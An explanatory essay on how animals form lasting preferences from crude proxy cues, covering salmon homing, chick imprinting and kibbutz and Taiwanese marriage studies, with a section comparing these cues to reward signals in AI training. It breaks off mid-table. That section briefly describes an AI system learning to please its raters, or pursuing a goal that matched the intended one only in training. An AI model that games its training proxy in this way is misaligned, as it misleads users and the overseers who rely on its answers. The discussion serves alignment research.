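# Simple cues that produce stable preferences in animals, and whether AI training can copy them

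## What is a proxy cue, and when does it count as robust?

Children can tell who eats and sleeps in their household, but not who is genetically related to them. Among the hunter-gatherers humans descend from, the other children in a household were mostly brothers and sisters, so someone who came to treat childhood housemates as siblings would usually be right.

The shared household is a proxy cue, a detectable signal that a learner responds to in place of something it cannot detect. The target, here genetic kinship, is what the cue stands in for and what made responding to it useful. Proxy cues are common in animals. A newly hatched chick follows the first suitable moving object it sees, which is normally its mother. A rat avoids a taste that preceded sickness, which is normally the taste of something harmful. Sometimes an animal cannot detect the target because it lies in the future. *Cues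 and the optimal timing of activities under environmental changes* (McNamara, Barta and colleagues, 2011) models how organisms time activities such as breeding and migration by signals that forecast when resources will be available.

These signals are crude, but some of the preferences they produce last for years and appear in nearly every member of a species. This interests people who work on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, because developers also have to train on signals that stand in for what they want.

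### Selection and learning

The readiness to respond to a cue comes from natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses Darwin's example of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones run faster and starve less often, and their pups tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over many generations. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and fitness is heritable. Philosophers have since found counterexamples in edge cases (a population can meet all three conditions without changing if selection holds it at a stable mix), but the conditions are a fair guide to how an inborn response could spread. The same argument applies to a tendency to avoid mating with childhood housemates.

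The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* sets out the usual definition of fitness as a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring. If fitness were instead the number of offspring an animal actually leaves, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. Under the usual definition, a long-legged wolf that dies in a rockfall before breeding can still have been fit, just as a glass that never breaks can be fragile. Fitness also depends on how much the number of offspring varies between generations, not only on the average. A type of animal that leaves two offspring in every generation has four descendants after two generations, while a type that leaves one and then three has the same average but only three descendants. So a response to a cue can be fitter if it works tolerably in every generation than if it works very well in most and disastrously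 in a few.

Recognising kin takes both natural selection and learning. A child has to learn who its sister is, because that particular sister did not exist while selection was shaping the species. But the child cannot learn from scratch which cue to use, as Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) argue in *The architecture of human kin detection*. To discover which signals best predict relatedness, a learner would already have to know who its relatives were. Experience cannot correct the mistake in time either, since the harm of inbreeding falls on children born years later. This argument shows only that at least one cue must be inborn. Once that cue is working, a learner could pick up others by noticing which signals occur alongside it.

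So an animal need not want what selection favoured. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) call it a "seductive error" to merge the two levels and conclude from selection favouring fitness that animals strive for it. A man who feels no sexual interest in his sister, for example, is not trying to spare his descendants a genetic disease.

A trait's ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection shaped it, and those conditions determined whether responding to a cue improved fitness. Evolutionary psychologists call it the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Tooby and Cosmides define this as a statistical composite of the features of past environments that were relevant to the trait, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered to fitness. Each trait therefore has its own, and Tooby and Cosmides reject the common reading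 of the phrase as a particular landscape at a particular date. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Environments of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA)* contrasts colour vision, which was shaped by natural light on land over hundreds of millions of years, with human fathers' care for their children, for which the relevant conditions go back perhaps two million years.

### Cue validity

Cue validity measures how good a guide a cue is. It is the probability that the target is present given that the cue is present, in a stated environment:

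cue validity = P(target | cue)

An invented case shows why the definition has to include the environment. Suppose a girl lives in a camp of fifty children, four of whom are her siblings. She shares a household with all four and one unrelated child, so the validity of the cue is 4/5, or 0.8. A child picked at random from the other 49 would be her sibling about 8% of the time. Now suppose the adults reorganise the camp into nurseries by age, and the girl grows up with ten other children, one of them a sibling. The validity falls to 0.1, hardly better than a random pick, even though her senses, memory and inborn readiness to respond have not changed.

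Tooby and Cosmides call this kind of change an environmental "mutation". They reason that each generation inherits its surroundings as well as its genes, and that an inborn response stays useful only if both are passed on largely unchanged. Their example is the communal nursery of the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together from infancy.

Two further points about the measure matter later on. It leaves out misses: in the reorganised camp, three of the girl's four siblings grow up in other nurseries, and the cue never marks them as kin at all. And a cue does not need high validity to be worth responding to, because mistakes differ in cost. Write v for the validity, B for the benefit of responding when the target is there, and C for the cost of responding when it is not. Responding pays on average when

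v × B > (1 − v) × C, which is the same as v > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of avoiding a real sibling is four times the loss from avoiding an unrelated person, the threshold is 1/5. The household cue, at 0.8, is well above it, but the nursery cue, at 0.1, is below it. If the benefit were twenty times the loss, the threshold would drop below 0.05, and even the nursery cue would be worth responding to. This is one reason selection can favour a response to a very crude cue.

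### Three tests of robustness

A preference can be robust in three senses, and one that is robust in one sense may be fragile in another. Reliable formation means that nearly every normally raised individual acquires the preference. Persistence means that the preference lasts after the learning that formed it has ended. Tracking means that the preference still picks out the target when the environment changes.

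The cue that Pacific salmon use to find their way home does well on formation and persistence but fails on tracking. The fish hatch in fresh water, go to sea, and return years later to spawn where they were born, finding the last part of the route largely by smell. The target is the birthplace, where the local population has adapted to the conditions. The cue is the smell of the water the fish experienced when young.

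On formation, Dittman and Quinn (1996), in *Homing in Pacific Salmon*, describe homing as general across the salmon family and usually precise, even though some populations reach the sea in one night and others take two months. They are describing populations and give no percentage of individuals. Coho salmon that researchers held in captivity during the stage when they would have migrated to sea homed less well as adults than fish released to make the journey, so a "normally raised" salmon seems to be one that has made the trip downstream.

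The evidence on persistence and tracking comes from experiments with artificial odours. In an early field study, *Imprinting to chemical cues*, Scholz and colleagues (1976) exposed young coho to one of two synthetic chemicals, morpholine or phenethyl alcohol, for a month and a half and then released them into Lake Michigan. Eighteen months later, in the spawning season, the researchers added each chemical to a different stream and monitored seventeen other sites. Most of the returning fish from each group were found in the stream that carried their chemical. Dittman and Quinn report a later experiment in which hatchery coho exposed to phenethyl alcohol while preparing for life at sea were also drawn to it as adults. An inborn liking probably doesn't explain the attraction to phenethyl alcohol, because the chemical provokes no innate response in the fish, according to *Evidence of Olfactory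 Imprinting at an Early Life Stage in Pink Salmon*, a later study that also used it.

So the preference had lasted a year and a half without reinforcement, which is what persistence requires. It also led the fish into streams they had never visited, because they followed the odour even though it no longer marked their home. Dittman and Quinn caution that work with single artificial odours in hatchery fish may make the process look simpler than it is, since wild salmon meet changing mixtures and may learn a sequence of smells on the way downstream. A wild fish is probably harder to mislead, but it would still be following smells.

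Biologists call this sort of failure in nature an evolutionary trap. The environment changes, and a response to a cue that used to serve an animal well becomes harmful. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* applies the idea to lake sturgeon, whose spawning follows temperature and the phases of the moon. A changing climate can make these cues unreliable.

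An experiment on sheep and goats suggests that more persistence is not always better. Kendrick and colleagues (2001), in *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences of their offspring*, gave newborn lambs to goat mothers and newborn kids to sheep. The experiment was small, with 21 lambs and 18 kids according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). As adults, both sexes preferred to socialize and mate with the foster mother's species, the males more strongly. The researchers then kept the animals for three years in flocks of their own species. The males' preferences hardly changed, while the females switched within one or two years to mating only with their own species, although they kept some social interest in the foster mother's species.

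The females' mating preference failed the test of persistence but did better than the males' on the test of tracking, because the females ended up preferring animals they could successfully breed with. The two tests need separate scores because a preference that nothing can shift will stay on a wrong object as firmly as on a right one.

### Stand-ins in AI training

A developer who wants a truthful assistant has a problem much like the child's. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. Nobody knows how to write a concern for truth into the weights by hand, so the developer trains on signals that tend to go with truth. One such signal is reward, which in AI is a number that the training process uses to strengthen behaviour (in animals, the word refers to neural signals with a similar function). If the reward comes from people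 who rate answers, a high rating is the proxy cue and a true answer is the target. The cue validity is the share of highly rated answers that are true, and it probably drops on questions where the raters cannot check the facts.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that problems with proxies share one underlying mechanism across neuroscience, economics and ecology. In their account, whenever incentives or selection rely on an imperfect measure of a goal, a pressure arises that tends to make the measure a worse guide to that goal, though often the failure is only partial. In the invented camp, the cue failed without any such pressure, as a side effect of the adults moving the children for their own reasons. An AI system is exposed to both problems, because training optimizes the rating directly and people then use the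 finished model in circumstances that training did not include.

The situations an AI system learns from are its training distribution, and those it encounters in use are its deployment distribution. Tracking depends on whether a cue that matches its target in training still does so in deployment. A system can stay competent in new situations while pursuing a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

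Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn in stages, and a developer can introduce a signal at any stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Midtraining, the last part of pretraining, uses data the developer has selected more carefully. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and reward to turn the model into an assistant.

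The three tests also apply to AI models, with small changes. To test reliable formation, a developer can repeat the training from different random starting weights and count how many of the resulting models have the preference. To test persistence, the developer can train the model further on something unrelated and check whether it still has the preference. Tracking is harder to check in advance, because deployment includes situations that nobody thought to test, and a model that has learned to please its raters will give the same answers as one that has learned to tell the truth whenever the raters can tell true answers from false ones.

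## How does a newly hatched bird learn whom to follow?

A newly hatched chick can walk but cannot defend itself or keep itself warm for long, so it has to stay close to its mother. It has never seen her, and its genes cannot contain a description of one particular hen. Filial imprinting solves this problem. The chick approaches a conspicuous object, learns its features simply by spending time near it, and afterwards prefers it to other objects.

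*Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes Konrad Lorenz's famous demonstration, in which goslings from his incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, which was Lorenz's boots. Most laboratory work since has used domestic chicks, because an experimenter can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see.

Researchers now usually explain imprinting by two processes. A predisposition attracts the chick to certain kinds of object before it has seen anything, and the chick then learns the features of whichever object it finds. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the evidence for this two-process theory, which also inspired a similar account of how human babies come to recognise faces. *Filial responses as predisposed and learned preferences* (Di Giorgio, Loveland and colleagues, 2017) reports that the two processes depend on brain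 systems that are at least partly separate.

### What attracts a chick that has seen nothing

Experiments that damaged chicks' brains revealed the predisposition. A chick's memory of its imprinting object depends on a small part of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019) describes how, in 1984, Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe compared the results of several experiments. Destroying the IMM eliminated chicks' preference for a coloured box or cylinder, but only weakened their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, a bird that resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, so something besides memory was drawing them to the fowl.

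Mark Johnson and Horn then tested which features of a stuffed hen attracted chicks. According to *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019), chicks showed no preference between an intact stuffed hen and one whose large parts were in the wrong places, as long as the head and neck were whole. They did prefer the intact hen to a "texture hen", a skin cut into very small pieces and stuck on a box in random order. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head region attracted the chicks. Because much of their case rested on chicks failing to choose between two objects, Rosa-Salva and colleagues tested the head directly.

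Researchers hatched chicks in darkness and, about a day later, played them three hours of music. They did this because this predisposition emerges only after some general stimulation, such as sound, handling or exercise. The music gave the chicks no information about what a hen looks like. After another day in the dark, each chick spent half an hour in a running wheel between two stuffed specimens, and a counter recorded how far it ran towards each. A chick with no preference would run equally far towards both.

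| Choice offered | Chicks that ran more towards the first | Average share of running towards the first |
|---|---|---|
| Intact hen or scrambled hen | 10 of 12 | 63% |
| Intact chick or scrambled chick | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| Duck with wings covered or duck with head covered | 10 of 11 | 66% |
| Polecat with trunk covered or polecat with head covered | 7 of 14 | 50% |

The groups were small and the preferences mild, but the duck result is good evidence that a visible head matters to chicks, even if it isn't a hen's. The polecat result is harder to interpret, because Johnson and Horn's chicks had approached a stuffed polecat as readily as a stuffed hen, whereas these chicks showed no preference for a polecat whose head was visible. Rosa-Salva and colleagues leave the question open. Fear of a predator may have cancelled the attraction, or something other than the head may attract chicks to a polecat.

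*When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen a human face or another chick preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled versions with matching colours. Some of the brain circuitry for this preference seems to be in place before the chick sees anything. *Face processing in animal models* reports recordings from single neurons in the nidopallium, a region that some researchers compare to the human prefrontal cortex. In chicks with no experience of faces, some of these neurons responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one or to parts of a face.

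Movement also attracts chicks, especially when an object seems to move by itself. Mascalzoni and colleagues (2010) found that chicks preferred an object that set itself in motion to one that moved only when something else hit it. Changes of speed attract them too. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) showed chicks two red circles on screens at opposite ends of a corridor. One circle moved steadily at about 4.6 centimetres a second, while the other switched between about 3.4 and 19.6. One-day-old chicks with no visual experience spent more time near the circle that changed speed.

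The clearest test of how crude the filter is used points of light. If an animator puts a light on each main joint of a walking animal and hides everything else, people still see an animal walking. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, made such an animation of a hen from 13 points. They made three others for comparison:

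- a "rigid" hen, in which a single frame of the animation rotated like a solid object;
- a "random" display, in which the 13 points drifted in arbitrary directions;
- a "scrambled" hen, in which every point moved exactly as in the walking hen but from a displaced starting position, so that human observers saw some unidentifiable creature.

The experimenters tested 765 chicks once each, for six minutes, with at least 95 chicks for every pair of displays. The chicks preferred both the walking hen and the scrambled hen to the rigid and random displays, and showed no preference between the walking hen and the scrambled one. When the experimenters added a walking cat, the chicks approached it as readily as they approached the walking hen.

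Vallortigara and colleagues suggest that the chicks responded to semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other while their distance from other points changes. Any animal with a skeleton moves like this. The experiment shows that this part of the filter does not distinguish a mother from a predator. It does not show that a chick would walk up to a live cat, because the cat in the experiment was only a set of dots, without fur, smell or sound.

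A filter this crude can still be reliable. In a normal nest, a large thing that moves like an animal when the eggs hatch is very likely to be the hen. The rare mistakes may also have little evolutionary effect, because a chick whose first visitor is a cat would probably die whatever it preferred.

### Recent work on animacy detection

Biologists call the ability to pick out living things animacy detection, and recent research has begun to locate it in the brain. *Noncortical coding of biological motion in newborn chicks’ brain* (Lorenzi, Nadalin and colleagues, 2024) compared chicks that had just seen animal-like motion with chicks that had seen rigid motion. The two groups differed in evolutionarily old parts of the brain, including the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, which helps regulate social behaviour in many vertebrates.

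Chicks may also hatch with some sensitivity to whether two animals face each other. Earlier work had found that naive chicks prefer hens shown as moving points of light when the hens face each other rather than stand back to back. Morandi-Raikova, Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *The naive brain detects face-to-face biological motion*, looked for a matching difference in brain activity. They found one in the rear outer part of the right nidopallium, but none in the older social regions they examined. The study needs a larger replication because it had only 18 chicks, all female, with nine for each display, and the direct comparison between the displays just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

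A March 2026 editorial by Vallortigara, Fujita and Pavlova, in *Processing of face and other animacy cues in the brain*, introduces work on animacy or face recognition in fish, dogs, chimpanzees and arthropods. The editors suggest that all vertebrate brains, not just those of chicks, are predisposed to tell living from non-living things, but say that researchers are far from knowing which mechanisms different species share.

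### Learning one object's features

Once a chick is near a suitable object, it learns quickly. To measure what it has learned, researchers let it choose between the familiar object and a new one. Its preference score is the percentage of its approach activity that it directs at the familiar object. A score of 50 means no preference, and 100 means the chick approached only the familiar object. McCabe reports that 15 minutes with a rotating, brightly lit red box or blue cylinder produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of exposure gives about the same score.

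When experimenters showed chicks the other object the next day, the preference for the first object weakened less in the chicks that had received the extra 45 minutes of training. Two chicks can therefore score the same on a simple choice test even though one has a much more durable preference.

Chicks also learn to make finer distinctions with longer exposure. After four sessions of 50 minutes with one stuffed jungle fowl, they could tell it from another with similar plumage. A temporary preference for novelty may help. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment by Jackson and Bateson in which chicks could press a pedal to see either a familiar colour or a new one. After 15 minutes of exposure they worked to see the new colour, and after an hour they chose the familiar one. In a nest, this brief interest in slightly new sights would lead a chick to look at its mother from several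 angles before it settled on her.

The learning happens largely in the IMM. Removing the region before training prevents imprinting, and so does blocking one of its receptors for the neurotransmitter glutamate. In one experiment that McCabe describes, researchers stimulated the IMM with either 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses per second. Afterwards the chicks approached a light that flashed at the same rate as the pulses they had received, although they had never seen it flash before.

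Chicks also need sleep to retain the memory. Experimenters let one group rest in the dark between five and eleven hours after training began. They disturbed a second group during the same hours by turning its running wheel for one minute every half hour, then let it rest. The rested chicks later had an average preference score of 85. The disturbed chicks averaged 56, which was no evidence of imprinting, even though they had rested later.

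The predisposition affects what a chick learns as well as where it goes. Miura and Matsushima (2016), in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*, trained chicks on coloured points of light and then tested them with plain screens, so only colour could guide their choice. Chicks that had watched a walking chick made of red points learned to prefer red. Scrambling the points did not significantly reduce the effect, but chicks learned much less when the chick-shaped set of points slid in a straight line. Each of these groups had only ten chicks, but the result suggests that animal-like motion, which chicks respond to without learning, helps determine which colour they become attached to. The chicks that approached most during training were not generally the ones that learned most, so more running does not seem to explain the result.

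### What opens and closes the sensitive period

Imprinting happens most easily during a sensitive period early in life. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* puts this period at roughly the first three days. Other estimates are shorter or longer, partly because the period depends on what the chick experiences.

The main chemical control on imprinting is the thyroid hormone T3. Its level in the brain starts to rise on the fifteenth day of incubation, about six days before hatching, and peaks just before the chick hatches. An enzyme in the brain's blood vessels makes T3 from a less active hormone in the blood, and blocking this enzyme prevents imprinting. Imprinting brings more T3 into the brain, but if a chick does not imprint, the level falls within a few days.

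A chick that has had nothing to imprint on usually loses the ability to imprint by four to six days of age. An injection of the thyroid hormone T3 restores the ability in about 30 minutes, according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*. McCabe reports that extra hormone cannot extend the sensitive period beyond about ten days after hatching. The hormone seems to act partly through GABA, a neurotransmitter that mostly makes neurons less active. Activating one type of GABA receptor in the IMM suppresses imprinting on the first day, and blocking that type on the fourth day extends the sensitive period.

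The same hormone affects the predispositions. Lorenzi and colleagues found that the preference for changing speed was present on day one and gone by day three. Blocking T3 production on day one abolished it, and injecting T3 on day three restored it in females but not in males. However, females injected with only the carrier fluid on day three preferred the circle with constant speed, perhaps because the needle had frightened them, which makes the effect of T3 harder to interpret. The simplest reading is that one hormone keeps the predispositions and the learning active at the same time. A chick that could still learn after losing its predispositions would be more likely to learn to follow the wrong thing.

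The sensitive period can also end through the chick's own behaviour. Once a chick has an attachment, it avoids unfamiliar objects, so it gets few chances to learn about them. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* distinguishes this avoidance from a loss of the ability to learn. A chick that runs away from a second object can still imprint on it if an experimenter keeps them together for long enough. Imprinting may also make the brain more flexible. In *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks*, imprinted chicks did better than unimprinted ones on tasks that required them to switch or reverse a learned rule.

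### Imprinting can be reversed

Experiments have shown since at least 1968 that imprinting can be reversed. That year, Salzen and Meyer imprinted chicks on a green or a blue ball and then kept them with a ball of the other colour. The chicks strongly preferred the original ball at first, but after prolonged exposure to the second ball they preferred that one. Lorenz had stressed that imprinting was irreversible, and the claim is still common in popular accounts.

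The first attachment leaves a trace. Cherfas and Scott repeated the reversal in 1981 and then isolated the chicks for three days, and the original preference came back. Bolhuis and Bateson (1990) tested whether the chicks had forgotten both objects and fallen back on an inborn favourite. The chicks returned to whichever object they had seen first, so the later learning must have overridden the earlier attachment without erasing it.

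A chick's preference can also change without any training on a second object. Miura, Nishi and Matsushima (2020), in *Combined predisposed preferences for colour and biological motion*, cite several experiments from the 1980s in which chicks imprinted on an artificial object and then gradually came to prefer a stuffed hen. The head-and-neck predisposition explains the shift. It takes time to emerge, and experimenters can trigger it only between about 10 and 40 hours after hatching, so a chick may imprint on a box before its preference for hens reaches full strength.

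Attachments to natural-looking objects also seem to last longer. In *The power of innate*, researchers gave chicks a short training session with either a box or a stuffed fowl. Ten minutes later, the box-trained chicks had the stronger preference for their object. A day later, their preference had dropped, while the fowl-trained chicks' preference had held steady.

This slower predisposition makes the system more robust than it would be if the first attachment were permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that one chick in ten first attaches itself to something other than a hen. If that attachment were final, 10% of chicks would keep following the wrong thing. If the later pull towards hens corrects four out of five of these errors, only 2% would. Forgetting could also undo a bad first attachment, but it would weaken good attachments just as much. The pull towards hens mostly changes bad attachments,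 since a chick that is already following a hen has little reason to leave her.

Miura and colleagues found signs that a wrong first object can even help with the correction. They showed chicks two animations at once, one of a walking chicken and one that moved in a straight line. When the walking animation was red and the other yellow, the chicks learned to prefer red. With the colours swapped, the chicks formed no preference, apparently because a bias towards red counteracted the attraction of animal-like motion. Other chicks first spent time with a rigidly moving artificial object, which strengthened their preference for animal-like motion. These chicks learned to prefer yellow when the walking animation was yellow.

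Miura and colleagues propose that when a chick follows any moving object, even a toy, the hormone T3 enters its brain, strengthens its attraction to animal-like motion and prepares its memory system for more learning. When a hen appears, the chick would then be drawn to her and able to learn her features. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) had already tested part of this by training chicks on a rotating red toy while raising or blocking T3. Extra T3 strengthened the chicks' later preference for animal-like motion. The complete sequence, from following a toy to a lasting attachment to a live hen, is still a hypothesis.

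The correction works only if a hen, or something like one, is present. It also relies on features that hens share with many other animals, so it can shift a chick's attachment from a box to a bird but will do little to redirect a chick that has attached itself to a duck.

### Birds attached to boxes and people

When the mother is missing, a wide range of inanimate objects can take her place, according to *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*, a 1991 review. In *Novel object recognition in the dorsomedial and ventral hippocampus*, a 2026 experiment on a different subject, each of 28 chicks lived alone with a red plastic cylinder as its social companion, which the researchers describe as standard practice.

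Attachment to the wrong species can do lasting harm because early experience also influences a bird's later choice of mate. This influence, called sexual imprinting, is a separate process from filial imprinting and has a later and longer learning period. The best-known example of the harm is Tex, a whooping crane that people raised by hand at San Antonio Zoo in the 1960s, when very few of her species were left. As an adult, she courted people and ignored male cranes. George Archibald, a co-founder of the International Crane Foundation, danced with her over several seasons to bring her into breeding condition. She finally produced a chick in 1982 through artificial insemination.

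Starting in 1975, biologists in Idaho put whooping crane eggs in the nests of sandhill cranes. The foster parents raised some of the chicks and led them on migration, but the survivors never formed breeding pairs with each other. Biologists attributed much of this failure to the chicks' sexual imprinting on sandhill cranes.

In later programmes, keepers wore loose white costumes to hide the human outline, kept silent, and fed the chicks with a puppet shaped like an adult crane's head. The head is the part of the body that attracted the birds in the chick experiments. From 2001 to 2015, costumed pilots in ultralight aircraft led young whooping cranes from Wisconsin to Florida to teach them a migration route that no living bird could show them.

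The cranes learned the route, many survived to adulthood, and they paired with their own species, so the costumes seem to have prevented what happened to Tex. But the pairs raised very few chicks. The US Fish and Wildlife Service ended the aircraft-led migrations after the 2015 season, partly out of concern that birds raised so artificially had missed something they needed to become good parents. Swarms of biting flies also drove cranes off their nests, and it is hard to separate the two causes. A puppet can show a chick whom to follow, but it may not provide everything else the chick would learn from a real parent.

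### How imprinting scores

Imprinting forms reliably in chickens, ducks and quail, and does not depend on one breed. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds overall preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one. The breeds did not differ significantly in the first five minutes, though they behaved differently as the test went on. Most experiments report group averages, so there is no good figure for the share of individuals that imprint. Some chicks show no preference after brief training in a laboratory, but a chick in a nest has days with its mother. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* also notes that preferences are stronger for objects that chicks are predisposed to approach.

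Imprinting can outlast a chick's need to follow its hen. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, report that hens and chicks stay in contact for up to three months. With adequate exposure, imprinting can influence behaviour at least until the start of adulthood. The preference survives days without the object, but weeks with something else might well override it, as the second ball did for Salzen and Meyer's chicks.

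The cue's weakness is that it identifies the mother only if she is nearby when the eggs hatch. A chick hatched in an incubator still becomes attached to something, such as a cylinder or a pair of boots. The slower predisposition can correct some of these mistakes if a hen appears while the chick can still learn.

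## Does growing up together produce sexual aversion?

A chick comes to prefer the animal it grows up beside. People who grow up together often become close too, but the experience seems to reduce their sexual interest in each other. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish sociologist and anthropologist, proposed in 1891 that people have an "innate aversion" to sex with anyone they have lived with closely since early childhood. He thought natural selection had favoured this aversion because childhood companions are usually brothers and sisters. If living together causes the aversion, it should also arise between unrelated children who share a home.

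Researchers call sexual aversion between people who grew up together the Westermarck effect. Most social scientists rejected the idea for much of the twentieth century, partly because of Sigmund Freud. He argued that people first desire members of their own family and that societies need an incest taboo to restrain those desires. Opinion began to shift in the 1960s, as anthropologists studied places where unrelated children grew up like siblings.

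### Why inbreeding is costly

Many harmful gene variants are recessive, meaning they do damage only in someone who inherits a copy from each parent. Most people carry a few without knowing it. Suppose a man carries one such variant, and so does one in a hundred people in the general population. If he has a child with an unrelated woman, there is a 1 in 100 chance that she is a carrier and then a 1 in 4 chance that the child inherits two copies, so the child's overall risk is 1 in 400. His sister has about a 1 in 2 chance of carrying the variant, because they have the same parents, so the risk for a child of theirs is about 1 in 8. The same reasoning applies to every rare recessive variant he carries.

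Lieberman and colleagues mention that inbreeding is also harmful because parasites do more damage among genetically similar hosts. They argue that inbreeding matters most in long-lived species with few offspring, such as humans.

### Marriages in the kibbutz

Studies of ordinary siblings cannot show whether a shared childhood reduces desire, because siblings also share genes and know about the incest taboo. The kibbutzim, Israel's rural collective communities, seemed to offer a better test. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim raised children in communal houses from birth. Groups of about 15 children of similar age ate, slept, bathed and studied together, and saw their parents for two to four hours each afternoon.

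The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined the marriages of nearly everyone in the second generation. Shor and Simchai (2009) summarise his results in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*. Of 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim, only 14 came from the same peer group, and none of them had been together throughout their first six years. That rate is 0.5%, compared with the roughly 4% that Shepher had calculated as the expected rate in small groups. He also studied all 65 second-generation adolescents and adults in one kibbutz and found no sexual activity within peer groups, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*.

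Marriage is a poor measure of desire, though, because a person can be attracted to a classmate but marry someone else. Most kibbutz children went on to serve in the army, where they met many other potential partners. The marriage rate may not even have been unusually low. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a 1985 reanalysis by Hartung, who found that the rate was close to what one would expect given the other available partners. If Hartung was right, Shepher's figures are weak evidence of aversion.

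### Marriages in Taiwan

Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in Taiwan adopted a young girl, often a baby, and raised her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls this a "minor marriage". In a "major marriage", the parents waited until their son was grown, and the couple usually first met on their wedding day. Parents arranged both kinds and wanted grandchildren from both, so major marriages are a useful comparison group.

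Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from household registers that Taiwan's Japanese colonial government began compiling in 1905. Women who had joined their husband's family at an early age had a fertility rate 40% lower than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. Wolf also asked the relatives and neighbours of 551 women about the women's extramarital affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had an affair, though these secondhand reports are weaker evidence than the registers.

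The size of the effect depended on the girl's age when she arrived. The last column of the table subtracts five births for each divorce, which is Wolf's rough estimate of how many children a divorced woman would otherwise have had.

| Wife's age when she met her future husband | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Births adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
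| 6 | 235 | 194 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

Wolf concludes that living together from any age before ten reduces attraction, most of all when it begins before three. Both sexes seem to be affected. Some couples adopted a girl before they had a son, so she was already a small child when her future husband was born. These pairs went on to have 193 births per 1,000 years of marriage, against 180 when the girl was the baby and the boy the small child. The effect depended on the younger partner's age when they met.

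Critics have proposed other reasons why minor marriages went badly. The adopted girls often received harsh treatment, and their marriages had low status and attracted ridicule. Shor adds an argument from the anthropologist Dwight Read, who points out that families raised the couple as brother and sister and corrected this only around the time they married, so the marriage would have felt to them like breaking the incest taboo.

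Low status cannot easily explain the differences in the table, because girls who arrived at nine had low status as well as those who arrived as babies. The other two objections are harder to dismiss, because a girl who arrived earlier had more years to be treated badly and to come to think of the boy as her brother.

The result is also hard to call an aversion. Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so many of these couples must have kept some sexual interest in each other. They make the same point about Justine McCabe's study of a Lebanese village, where the children of two brothers often grew up together and then married. These couples had 23% fewer children than others and four times the divorce rate. Because the spouses were cousins, inbreeding may account for some of the shortfall in children.

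### A model with two cues

Lieberman and colleagues propose that living together is only one of the cues people use to detect a sibling. A better cue is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which they call maternal perinatal association. Among hunter-gatherers, a baby that one's mother was nursing was almost certainly a brother or sister. But only the older of two siblings can use this cue, since the younger was not yet born when the older was a baby. The younger sibling has to rely on the number of years the two live together while their parents are looking after them.

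In their model, one part of the mind registers whether the maternal cue is present, and another registers how many years two people have lived together. A "kinship estimator" uses this information to give each familiar person a kinship index, a single number for how closely related they are. The index controls two separate systems, one for altruism and one for sexual attraction. A high index makes someone more willing to help the person and less willing to have sex with them.

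The model makes two predictions that a general theory of familiarity does not. A cue that increases helpfulness towards a sibling should also increase disgust at the idea of sex with that sibling, because the same estimate of kinship controls both. Years of shared residence should matter much less when the maternal cue is available, because that cue is better evidence of kinship.

Lieberman and colleagues tested these predictions by surveying more than 600 people, most of them around 20 years old. To measure altruism, they asked participants how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. To measure aversion, they asked how disgusting participants would find sexual acts with a sibling. They also asked participants to rank 19 acts, including sex between an unnamed brother and sister, by how morally wrong they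 were.

They counted the maternal cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a biological mother. This measure is indirect because it assumes the older child saw the mother caring for the baby. The table gives the correlation between years of living together and each response. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

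| Response | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
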